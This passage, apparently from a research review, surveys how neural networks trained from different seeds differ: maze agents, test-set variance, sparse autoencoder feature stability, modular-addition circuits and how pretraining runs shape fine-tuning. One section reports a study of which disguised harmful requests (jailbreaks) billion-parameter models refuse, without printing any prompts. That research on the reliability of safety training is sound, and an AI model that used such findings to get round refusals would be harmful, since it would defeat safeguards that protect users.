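The agents that chose the green line had probably learned to detect colour, although they appeared to have learned about shape. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that some agents had learned to find the yellow line mainly from the red grid and others mainly from the green one. Both methods work equally well in training, so the two grids provide redundant features. In support of this explanation, an agent's choice between a green and a red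 line predicted 56 percent of the variance in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Because the rest of the variance is unaccounted for, the colour grids are only part of the explanation.

The researchers then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent navigated well and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. They found it by searching a large table of results for anything unusual, which is likely to turn up something. But they tested every agent in 1,000 mazes per pair, so a few lucky choices can't explain a strong preference. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, a family of ten runs has about a 2 percent chance of containing one, and a family of fifty has about a 9 percent chance.

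### Variance from a finite test set

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that much of the difference between runs does not reflect differences in their quality. For each of several training lengths, he trained 60,000 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10. After the longest training, accuracy averaged 94.4 percent, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into halves and found that choosing the best seeds was not worthwhile, because the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

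The reason is that runs make nearly independent errors. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2 percent of the runs and another by 60.7 percent. If errors on the two are independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 22.0 percent, of the runs should get both right, and 21.8 percent did. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. With independent errors, the variance of the error rate on n images is

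(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

just as for the average of n biased coin flips. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 that Jordan observed. From the small excess, he estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

Jordan also argues that this variance is unavoidable. The words "harmless and inevitable" appeared in an earlier title of the paper, cited in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023). Jordan observes that runs are calibrated as a group, so that among pictures that 70 percent of runs label "cat", about 70 percent are cats. In a task with two classes, if a share q of runs answer "cat" for each picture in a group, then about a share q of those pictures are cats. A run then errs on them with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1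 − q), and the variance of its answer is half that, q(1 − q). If runs have nearly equal underlying accuracy, the variance of the test error is therefore about the average error divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. For an error of 5 percent and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points. Scores on a finite test must therefore vary between runs as long as classifiers make mistakes and remain calibrated in this way.

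This reasoning probably explains much of the small spread in ordinary test scores, such as those of Madaan and colleagues' models on COPA, but it doesn't explain the differences between models outside the training distribution. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of scores on a test of n examples can't exceed 50/√n percentage points. Even for a test of only 100 sentence pairs, that limit is 5 points, far too small to explain scores between 0 and 66 percent. For D'Amour and colleagues' 50,000 pixelated photographs, the limit is 0.22 points, but the standard deviation was 2.4. The maze agents' preferences over 1,000 mazes also differ by much more than independent errors could explain.

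Jordan reports two exceptions. The first is unstable training. Across 1,000 fine-tunings of the larger BERT on a paraphrase task, he estimated the standard deviation of underlying accuracy at 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the standard version. The second is a shift between training and test data. For 1,000 image classifiers, he estimated the standard deviation at 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches, but he leaves the reason for the difference open.

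"Harmless" also refers only to average accuracy. Runs with the same average accuracy still misclassify different images, so whether a patient's scan is classified correctly can depend on which run is used.

### Newer families and refusals

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show the same pattern in newer models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. Few runs fell in between, so an average would not have described either cluster.

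They also replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open language model, with random weights and trained it further from 80 seeds. Multiple-choice questions made up a tenth of the new data. Some of the half-billion-parameter runs learned to answer in the required format, while others scored close to zero. Every run with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format. Increasing model size can therefore remove some differences between seeds, although these runs shared most of their pretrained weights and so varied less than full pretraining runs would.

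Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive comparison of safety-relevant behaviour in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 language models of a billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes (particular selections and mixtures of training text). They gave every model the same further training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and repeated this training with a second seed, giving 150 models. They recorded how often each model refused each of 3,212 disguised harmful requests, then correlated these refusal rates between models.

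| What two models share | Mean correlation of refusal rates |
|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The figures are corrected for the noise from sampling only 20 responses per request. A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data lowered it by a further 0.032. The correlations ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes. In 98 percent of cases, a model's refusal pattern on 50 random requests was enough to identify which of the 75 pretraining runs it came from, even when the later training used a different seed.

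Overall refusal rates depended more on the data. The recipe accounted for 49 percent of the variation in refusal rates between models, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the later seed for 19 percent, though the margins of error are wide. A developer who repeats pretraining might therefore get a model that refuses about as often as the first but fails on different requests. Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between models from shared and separate pretraining runs with other safety data, and in models of 150 and 300 million parameters. The gap also appeared in a smaller check with human labels, so errors by the automatic judge don't explain it.

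Such variation can also arise after pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the most extreme case was a small Llama model whose harmfulness score after fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed and on randomness in its responses. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from three seeds for each of two reward objectives. Under one objective, a measured effect on behaviour was positive in two runs and negative in the third.

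Runs in the same family can also be similar in some respects and different in others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of the same configuration all reasoned entirely in Greek, with average reasoning lengths between 132 and 152 words. But the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent.

### Initial weights, data order and hardware

These families differ in what they vary. Van der Wal and colleagues changed the initial weights and the data order together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. Madaan and colleagues kept the data order fixed and showed that different initial weights are enough to produce some variation, but they had no matching family with fixed initial weights and different data orders. Jordan reviews earlier experiments that disagree about which matters more. Two found that initial weights do,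 and another found that data order does.

Summers and Dinneen may have explained the disagreement in 2021. They found that changing a single bit in a network's starting weights made its predictions differ as much as a completely new seed did. Jordan reproduced the result, although it depended on how long training lasted. If training magnifies any small difference until the runs are fully separate, fixing one source of randomness would remove little of the variation as long as another remained, so it makes little sense to ask what share comes from each source.

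Two training runs with the same seed can still produce different models. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and because computers round, (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the original seed, data order and starting weights, but on different hardware and software. The two repeats differed from each other only through such hardware effects. After the same safety training, their refusal rates matched each other's and the original's barely more closely than those of models from different seeds match. Closely matching models therefore got their similar refusals from the trained network they shared, not from the shared seed.

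Differences can also arise late in pretraining. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which branches of one pretraining run differed only in the last 1 percent of their tokens, yet showed different refusal behavior after identical further training.

### Causes that behaviour does not reveal

Comparing outputs can show that runs differ, but seldom why. A BERT model that fails when subject and object are swapped may not represent word order, or may represent word order but not use it for this judgement. Two models with the same score may also fail for different reasons. The seven probes of van der Wal and colleagues are too coarse to settle such questions, because they test for broad properties that nearly every language model needs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek came closer to finding a cause by changing one colour at a time, but few tasks have inputs that researchers can separate into parts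 so easily.

Small families also give poor estimates of how much runs vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates from three runs that the standard deviation of average accuracy is 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Small families would also usually not include rare outcomes like the unusual maze agent.

Nobody has published repeated pretraining runs of a frontier model, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible. The evidence from smaller models is mixed. Larger language models became more similar to one another late in training, and the larger Qwen models all learned the answer format. But when D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a large image classifier 30 times, its results had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on photographs with reduced contrast, compared with 0.1 points on ordinary ones. The refusal patterns of billion-parameter models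 also still depended heavily on the pretraining run. To trace such differences to particular features, researchers have to compare the networks' internals piece by piece, or change a representation before fine-tuning and see whether the outcome changes.

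## Comparing single features and circuits between runs

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary depends on the autoencoder's own seed as well as on the network, so anyone who uses these dictionaries to compare two networks has to account for differences between the autoencoders. Researchers can measure those differences by training several autoencoders on the same network and changing only the seed.

### Many dictionaries for one network

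Each feature in an autoencoder's dictionary has two vectors. The encoder vector detects the feature in the network's activations, and the decoder vector is what the autoencoder adds when it reconstructs those activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired every feature in one dictionary with exactly one feature in another to maximize the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They did this once for encoder vectors and once for decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

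Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, each with a dictionary of about 33,000 features, shared 42 percent of their features, although both had seen the same data in the same order. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the share was 30 percent. Adding more seeds slowly increased the share of features with a match, but among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 percent of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight.

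Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description predicted well when it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder's dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only that other autoencoder might have concluded that the network had no feature for such citations.

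Overlap between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was lower for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features for each input, than for older ones that use ReLU and a penalty on total activity. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries of the older type, had reported that seeds shared more than 90 percent of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which features survive a change of seed. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and varied only the initial weights. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. If X of them did, the feature's estimated reappearance probability was

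p = X/95.

They called features stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52 percent were stable and 10 percent unstable, and p averaged about 0.75.

That average is also the expected share of features that would reappear in a single new dictionary, so it can be compared with the 42 and 30 percent above. It is much higher partly because a match here requires only similar decoder vectors. The dictionaries were also smaller, and the networks and layers were different. There is therefore no general figure for how much of a dictionary depends on its seed, and any figure also depends on the matching threshold. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees between "matching" directions, and a stricter threshold makes more features count as unstable.

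The unstable features mattered less to GPT-2. They were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many of them to compensate. This still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than switching off the stable features. Unstable features also tended to concern the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 percent of those for stable features. Training the autoencoders for longer reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8 percent.

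They then repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. They found far fewer stable features, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a feature would appear again with another seed.

### Different directions in the same plane

Two dictionaries can have no direction in common and still describe the same part of the activations. Suppose a network represents the hour of the day as a point on a 24-hour circle. An autoencoder needs at least three directions to reconstruct every point, because it can only add features, not subtract them. One dictionary might have directions at midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and another at 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m.

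The point for 2 a.m. lies 30 degrees past midnight. The two dictionaries reconstruct it as

1.15 × (midnight) + 0.58 × (8 a.m.)

1.15 × (4 a.m.) + 0.58 × (8 p.m.).

Both sums are exact, and both use two features with the same pair of strengths. If all hours are equally common, the two dictionaries are equally good on average, so only the random start can determine which one training finds. The closest directions from the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, no features would match, and people would probably give them different names. But both sets of directions span the same plane, and the network is the same.

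This is called basis ambiguity. It resembles the free rotation of the hidden layer in linear networks, except that here the unconstrained choice is in the autoencoder.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that the unstable features of different dictionaries span similar subspaces. The directions that best summarised one dictionary's unstable features could approximate another's almost as well as that dictionary's own best directions. The researchers also built artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the autoencoders recovered the plane itself to a considerable extent.

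The result is less clear-cut in GPT-2 than in the artificial case. GPT-2's unstable features were far from confined to a plane, with an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the layer's width. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60 percent of the variance of a random direction, so it is more telling that the subspaces transferred so well between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that basis ambiguity may not explain every unstable feature. Some may arise because dictionaries of limited size include different rare patterns.

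### Matching features across different networks

When two networks are compared, differences can come from the networks themselves as well as from these effects of the tool. Li, Yosinski and colleagues matched individual neurons between networks in *Convergent Learning* (2015), and Gurnee and colleagues (2024) searched for "universal neurons" that recur in GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Matching neurons doesn't require a learned dictionary, but it can miss a feature that one network represents with a single neuron and another spreads over many.

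A more recent approach trains one dictionary for several networks at once. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, did this for four language models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. These models differ in architecture and in how they split text into tokens, among other things, and not just in their seeds. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so a shared feature can point in a different direction in each. The models share only the list of features and the passages of text on which each feature is active. During training, the features found in one model also had to help reconstruct the activations of the other three.

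The shared dictionary kept 96.6 percent of the explained variance that separate dictionaries achieved. When each model's encoder independently chose 128 features for the same piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four models. The strengths of these features also correlated between models about 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate dictionaries matched after training. Some of the disagreement between separately trained dictionaries therefore comes from the dictionaries rather than the models.

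However, the training rewarded agreement, so the figure of 59 out of 128 isn't a neutral measure of similarity. Ognev and colleagues addressed this partly by freezing the dictionary and attaching a model that had played no part in creating it, training only the new model's encoder and decoder. Across four such tests, the reconstructions explained an average of 98 percent as much variance as those from a dedicated dictionary. This shows that the list of features suits other models too, though the new encoder still learned to match the original models' feature selections.

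Features that respond to the same text may have different functions. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each labelled feature affected a model's output, and the scores had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Steering a shared feature often moved all four models towards the same concept, but steering some features that detected particular tokens had no such effect in any of them.

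*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares four training runs that differ only in their random seed. The model is a small transformer with three million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. Some of these heads form an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If "the cat" has appeared before, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the". It needs a head in the first layer that records which token came before each token, and a head in the second layer that uses this record to find the earlier match. Earlier work had identified these heads in all four runs.

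| Seed | Previous-token heads (layer 1) | Induction heads (layer 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 6, 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0, 3 | 1, 3 |

The numbering of the heads is arbitrary, because reordering the heads in a layer doesn't change the output. The seed had a more interesting effect on how the runs distributed the circuit. All four learned it, but two divided each job between two heads while the other two used one head per job.

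Wang and colleagues also compared the runs as a whole. They made small random changes to the weights of one head at a time and measured how the effect on the overall loss varied with the effect on a particular token. This gave each token 16 numbers, one per head, which they used to place the tokens on a two-dimensional map. The maps of all four runs looked much alike, with word endings along one side, repeated sequences along the other, and runs of blank spaces forming a projecting "fin". In two of the runs, but not the others, the fin broke away from the rest of the map during training and later rejoined it.

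The maps were compared by eye, so there is no figure for how much of their structure matches. In the most closely analysed run, a single direction accounted for 95 percent of the variance between tokens. That direction reflects whether the heads as a group favour or suppress a token, and this one broad pattern may explain much of the similarity between the maps.

### Clocks and pizzas

When a task is small enough, researchers can compare the whole algorithms that networks learn instead of lists of features. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed number n, as hours do on a clock. With n = 12, 8 + 6 = 2.

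In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo n, with n = 59. Many of the networks learned to place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/n, where k is a whole number called the frequency, so consecutive numbers are k/n of a turn apart. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways a network can compute the sum from these points.

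In the *clock* algorithm, which earlier researchers had found, the network adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, because

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.

Attention can provide the multiplication, since an attention head multiplies activations by weights that depend on the input. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

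In the *pizza* algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc. To find the right slices, the network has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can easily compute an absolute value. The score for an answer c is then approximately

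|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The table shows its effect for four sums that all equal 2 on a twelve-hour dial.

| Sum | Angle between the numbers | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

The midpoint for both 10 + 4 and 7 + 1 is the centre of the dial, but the sums have different answers, so a single pizza can't distinguish them. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, on which different pairs of numbers are opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 33 percent, compared with 91 percent with three circles.

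The extra factor also made it possible to tell the algorithms apart. In a network with constant attention, which cannot multiply in this way, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b. The dependence was much weaker in a network with ordinary attention. When the circles were isolated one at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula.

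These two networks differed in their architecture, so the seed doesn't explain the contrast between them by itself. Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention set between the two extremes. Among those that reached perfect accuracy and used circles, strong attention generally led to clocks and weak attention to pizzas. The transition was sharp, and it shifted as the networks became wider. Some networks seemed to combine both algorithms. About two thirds of the one-layer networks that solved the task failed a strict test for circles, and some of these arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. This qualifies the statement in *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) that circular arrangements appear consistently across studies of modular addition.

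### One scheme or two?

Two projects from 2025 argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of the same thing. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders, each of which narrows down the possibilities. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

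In their account, each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, both with the same frequency. It is active when the answer lies in a certain group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. These groups are looser than exact remainders, but each still rules out some answers, and the correct one gets support from every frequency. If a network uses m frequencies, the score for an answer c is roughly

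Σ cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n), summed over the m frequencies f.

For the correct answer every term is 1, so the total is m. For a wrong answer the terms usually differ and partly cancel. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to the logarithm of n is enough to separate the correct answer from the wrong ones with high probability. The clocks, pizzas and plain networks they trained followed this trend. On this view, networks can share a general method and still differ in which frequencies they use.

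Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't arise naturally. They grouped the hidden neurons by frequency and examined their inputs before the ReLU. In networks with ordinary attention, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance within a group, and the points formed a disc, as expected for the pizza. They found this even in the trained clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. In networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, the points instead formed a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions. The disc is a flattened version of that torus.

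Their theorem assumes that neurons only add a wave in a to a wave in b. This rules out a clock, which needs products of such waves. The argument therefore depends on how well real neurons fit the assumption, and the disc in the published clock model is good evidence that they do. But the original measurements still need an explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the correct answer's score depends entirely on a − b, the published pizza model scored 0.17 and the clock model 0.85. The two models may start from the same geometry and process it differently in later steps. Whether they use "the same circuit" depends on how detailed the description is.

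### One image, two networks

Modular addition networks look alike at some level of description, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that seem to have little in common inside despite almost identical outputs. The networks are small, and each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Running one on every pixel produces a picture that shows its complete behaviour. The activity of each hidden neuron can also be displayed as a picture.

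One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation. The software randomly changed the networks that generated the chosen images, sometimes adding neurons or connections. After many generations, one line of images produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into a standard layered form, gave a copy random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to reproduce the same image.

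In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The hidden neurons of the trained network displayed irregular patchworks, and the symmetry emerged only at the output. The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed how far the mouth was open and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing single weights distorted the image without any recognisable meaning. (The paper prints selected examples, but the full set is public.)

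The paper's term for the trained network's organisation is a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms produce things that a single mechanism could produce, such as the two halves of the face. It is entangled because changing one part also disturbs unrelated parts. The paper's hypothesis is that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, and that this harms generalisation, creativity and later learning.

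Given basis ambiguity, the trained network might contain orderly features that are spread across its neurons. Kumar and colleagues looked for such features by using principal component analysis to combine neurons into new directions. They also changed all the weights together along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the basis chosen for the activations. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways.

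The cause of the difference is less clear, because the two networks had different histories. The evolved one grew from a smaller network, and its ancestors' images were symmetric long before they resembled a skull. People also chose which images survived. In earlier work, researchers ran the same kind of evolution without human choices, using a finished Picbreeder image as the target. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters, not just gradient descent.

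It is also doubtful that findings from tiny image networks apply to large models. The trained network's data contained only one skull, so a general rule about skulls would not have helped the network fit it. A language model is trained on many examples of most regularities, and a single shared mechanism may be the easiest way to fit them all. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest training a network on many skulls to test whether its representation becomes unified. They also note that the architectures of large models might reduce the problem.

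Their evidence from large models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. The researchers point out that correct answers do not prove that a model has one mechanism for addition. For the same reason, GPT-3's wrong answers do not prove that it had several. They also cite studies of network internals that found collections of narrow rules for Othello and arithmetic. These studies are more direct evidence of fracture, but they do not show how much harm it does.

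*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested whether a more regular representation makes a practical difference. The researchers trained an autoencoder to reconstruct a network's hidden activity, and rewarded the network for making that activity easy to reconstruct. An image network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular hidden neurons than an ordinary one, with almost the same output. They also tested the method on transformers learning division modulo 97, a task where networks typically memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. When both versions used weight decay, the median run with the extra reward reached 99 percent accuracy on new examples in about a twelfth as many steps.

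Gradient descent can produce more regular representations when the training objective rewards them, and this can speed up generalisation. However, the comparison counts only the transformer's training steps, not the computation used to train the autoencoder. It also doesn't isolate regularity as the cause of the speedup, because the extra reward changes the gradients throughout training.

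## Intervention experiments: how pretraining seeds decide what fine-tuning can learn

Comparing finished networks can show that different runs produce different internal features, but not whether those differences affect what the networks learn later. Testing this requires changing a representation, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether fine-tuning turns out differently. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) did this with hundreds of pretraining runs. Their work follows two findings from 2022, that models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks and that fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features.

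### Same pretraining loss, different results

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models to fill in masked words in artificial text. They had written the rules that generated the text, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train the models until their loss was close to that minimum. They then fitted linear probes for hidden properties of a sentence, such as the grammatical category the generator had used at a given position.

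| Model | Pretraining loss | Probe accuracy, task A | Probe accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with an added objective meant to spoil later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is a hypothetical model whose internal activity consists only of the correct output probabilities. It has the lowest possible pretraining loss, but a linear probe performs worse on its internal activity than on an ordinary transformer's. So some of what makes a representation useful for later tasks must come from features, or forms of features, that the pretraining loss does not require. Larger models also scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher on later tasks than smaller models with almost the same pretraining loss, and models kept improving on those tasks after their pretraining loss had stopped falling.

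Liu and colleagues connect these differences with flatness, measured by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss along every weight. They prove that the noise from drawing random text slowly moves the weights along the set of optimal solutions towards flatter ones. In one comparison, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and the spoiled one 19.3. So ordinary training favours the more useful solutions to some extent. However, the spoiled model needed an objective designed to do harm, so the experiment doesn't show how much two ordinary runs with different seeds can differ.

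### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Fine-tuning can also make good pretrained features worse. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why for two-layer linear networks. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has produced the ideal feature h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. Developers attach a new readout weight v, which starts at zero, and fine-tune on examples where x₂ is always zero.

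If the feature is frozen and only v is trained, v rises to 1 and the network is correct for every input. If all the weights are trained, b₁ and v change together, but b₂ stays fixed because its gradient is multiplied by x₂, which is 0 in the fine-tuning data. Training stops when vb₁ = 1, and if the steps are small, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so b₁ ends at about 1.27 and v at about 0.79. The network then computes x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is correct on the fine-tuning data but 21 percent too small in the x₂ direction. Stopping earlier would increase this error because v is smaller at every earlier step.

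The example also suggests a remedy, which is to train the readout alone before training the other weights too. In the example, the error is already zero when the second stage begins, so no weights change. In real networks the error will not be exactly zero, but the features should change less. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, with ten sets of images that differed from the fine-tuning data.

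| Weights trained | Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Readout only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Readout first, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training all the weights still beat training only the readout on the two shifted sets that most resembled the familiar images. It also did better in a test with poorer pretrained features, which training could damage less and improve more. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* extends this kind of analysis to diagonal linear networks, a simpler type, and derives their exact error after fine-tuning from the initial weights and the task statistics.

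### A world of numbered cities

None of this explains why training runs with the same data and method produce better or worse features. That question is easier to study with a task for which researchers know the ideal representation. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) builds such a task from a map of 5,075 real cities at fixed coordinates on a flat plane. A small transformer never sees the coordinates. It reads only statements such as dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769, in which arbitrary numbers stand for the cities.

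The statements come from seven tasks: finding the distance between two cities, the area of a triangle, an angle, a compass direction, or a perimeter, and determining whether a city lies inside a polygon or whether two line segments cross. Linear probes could recover the cities' coordinates from models trained on any one of the first six tasks. No model learned the crossing task when trained on it alone, but every model learned it when trained on it together with another task.

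The models need the coordinates but can represent them in different forms, and both the task and the seed affected the form. Training on distances produced long threads of cities, while training on angles produced a curved sheet. Training models on two or three tasks made their representations more alike. Even among models with no task in common, the average similarity (measured with CKA) rose to about 0.85 in the later layers. This fits the idea that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. The map took shape in roughly the first 15 percent of training and hardly changed afterwards, although accuracy continued to rise.

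Park then took a model that had learned all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on statements about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After fine-tuning on angles, the model could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances it could not. Fine-tuning on distances together with a second task usually gave worse results than fine-tuning on the better of the two alone, and a probe fitted to the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when distances were left out. Models trained only on distances also had the representations least similar to those of the other single-task models. Park describes this link as correlational because the experiments did not vary that similarity to test its effect.

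### 278 runs of the same pretraining

Yang and Park pretrained a six-layer transformer 278 times on a version of this world with 5,175 cities, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data between runs. They divided the cities into two regions, the Americas and the rest of the world, but the pretraining statements freely mixed cities from both.

Fine-tuning used a new, eighth task. Given four cities, the model had to output the signed angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees. All four cities in a fine-tuning example came from the same region. Test questions combined cities from both regions, so a model could do well only if its two regional maps fitted together.

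The final pretraining losses of all 278 runs lay within 5 percent of each other, but accuracy on the cross-region test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 runs reached 0.30, and 3 of those reached 0.40. Another 47 scored above 0.205, Yang and Park's threshold for any real generalisation, and the other 216 stayed below it. For comparison, guessing gives 0.06, always naming the most common angle gives 0.10, and models that had never seen the two regions together reached at most 0.20. Each score is the run's highest at any point during fine-tuning, so all the scores are slightly inflated.

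On new questions within one region, the median run scored 0.89, and runs that failed the cross-region test often did as well as runs that passed it. Pretraining loss only weakly predicted cross-region accuracy (correlation −0.41), and the 27 runs with the lowest loss included only 2 of the 15 best. To rule out small differences in loss as the cause, the researchers also fine-tuned from checkpoints where each run's loss on held-out text first reached 0.960 ± 0.005, which were usable for 266 of the 278 runs. Cross-region accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and the runs ranked in much the same order as before.

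The fine-tuning seed mattered less than the pretraining run. When Yang and Park fine-tuned each of 43 randomly chosen pretraining runs with ten different seeds, the pretraining run accounted for about 74 percent of the variance in the results. A smaller test gave 90 percent, but they had picked its seven runs to span the whole range of scores, which raises the figure. In that test, the two good runs always scored at least 0.31 and the two poor ones at most 0.10. Runs in between were less predictable, and one scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on the fine-tuning seed.

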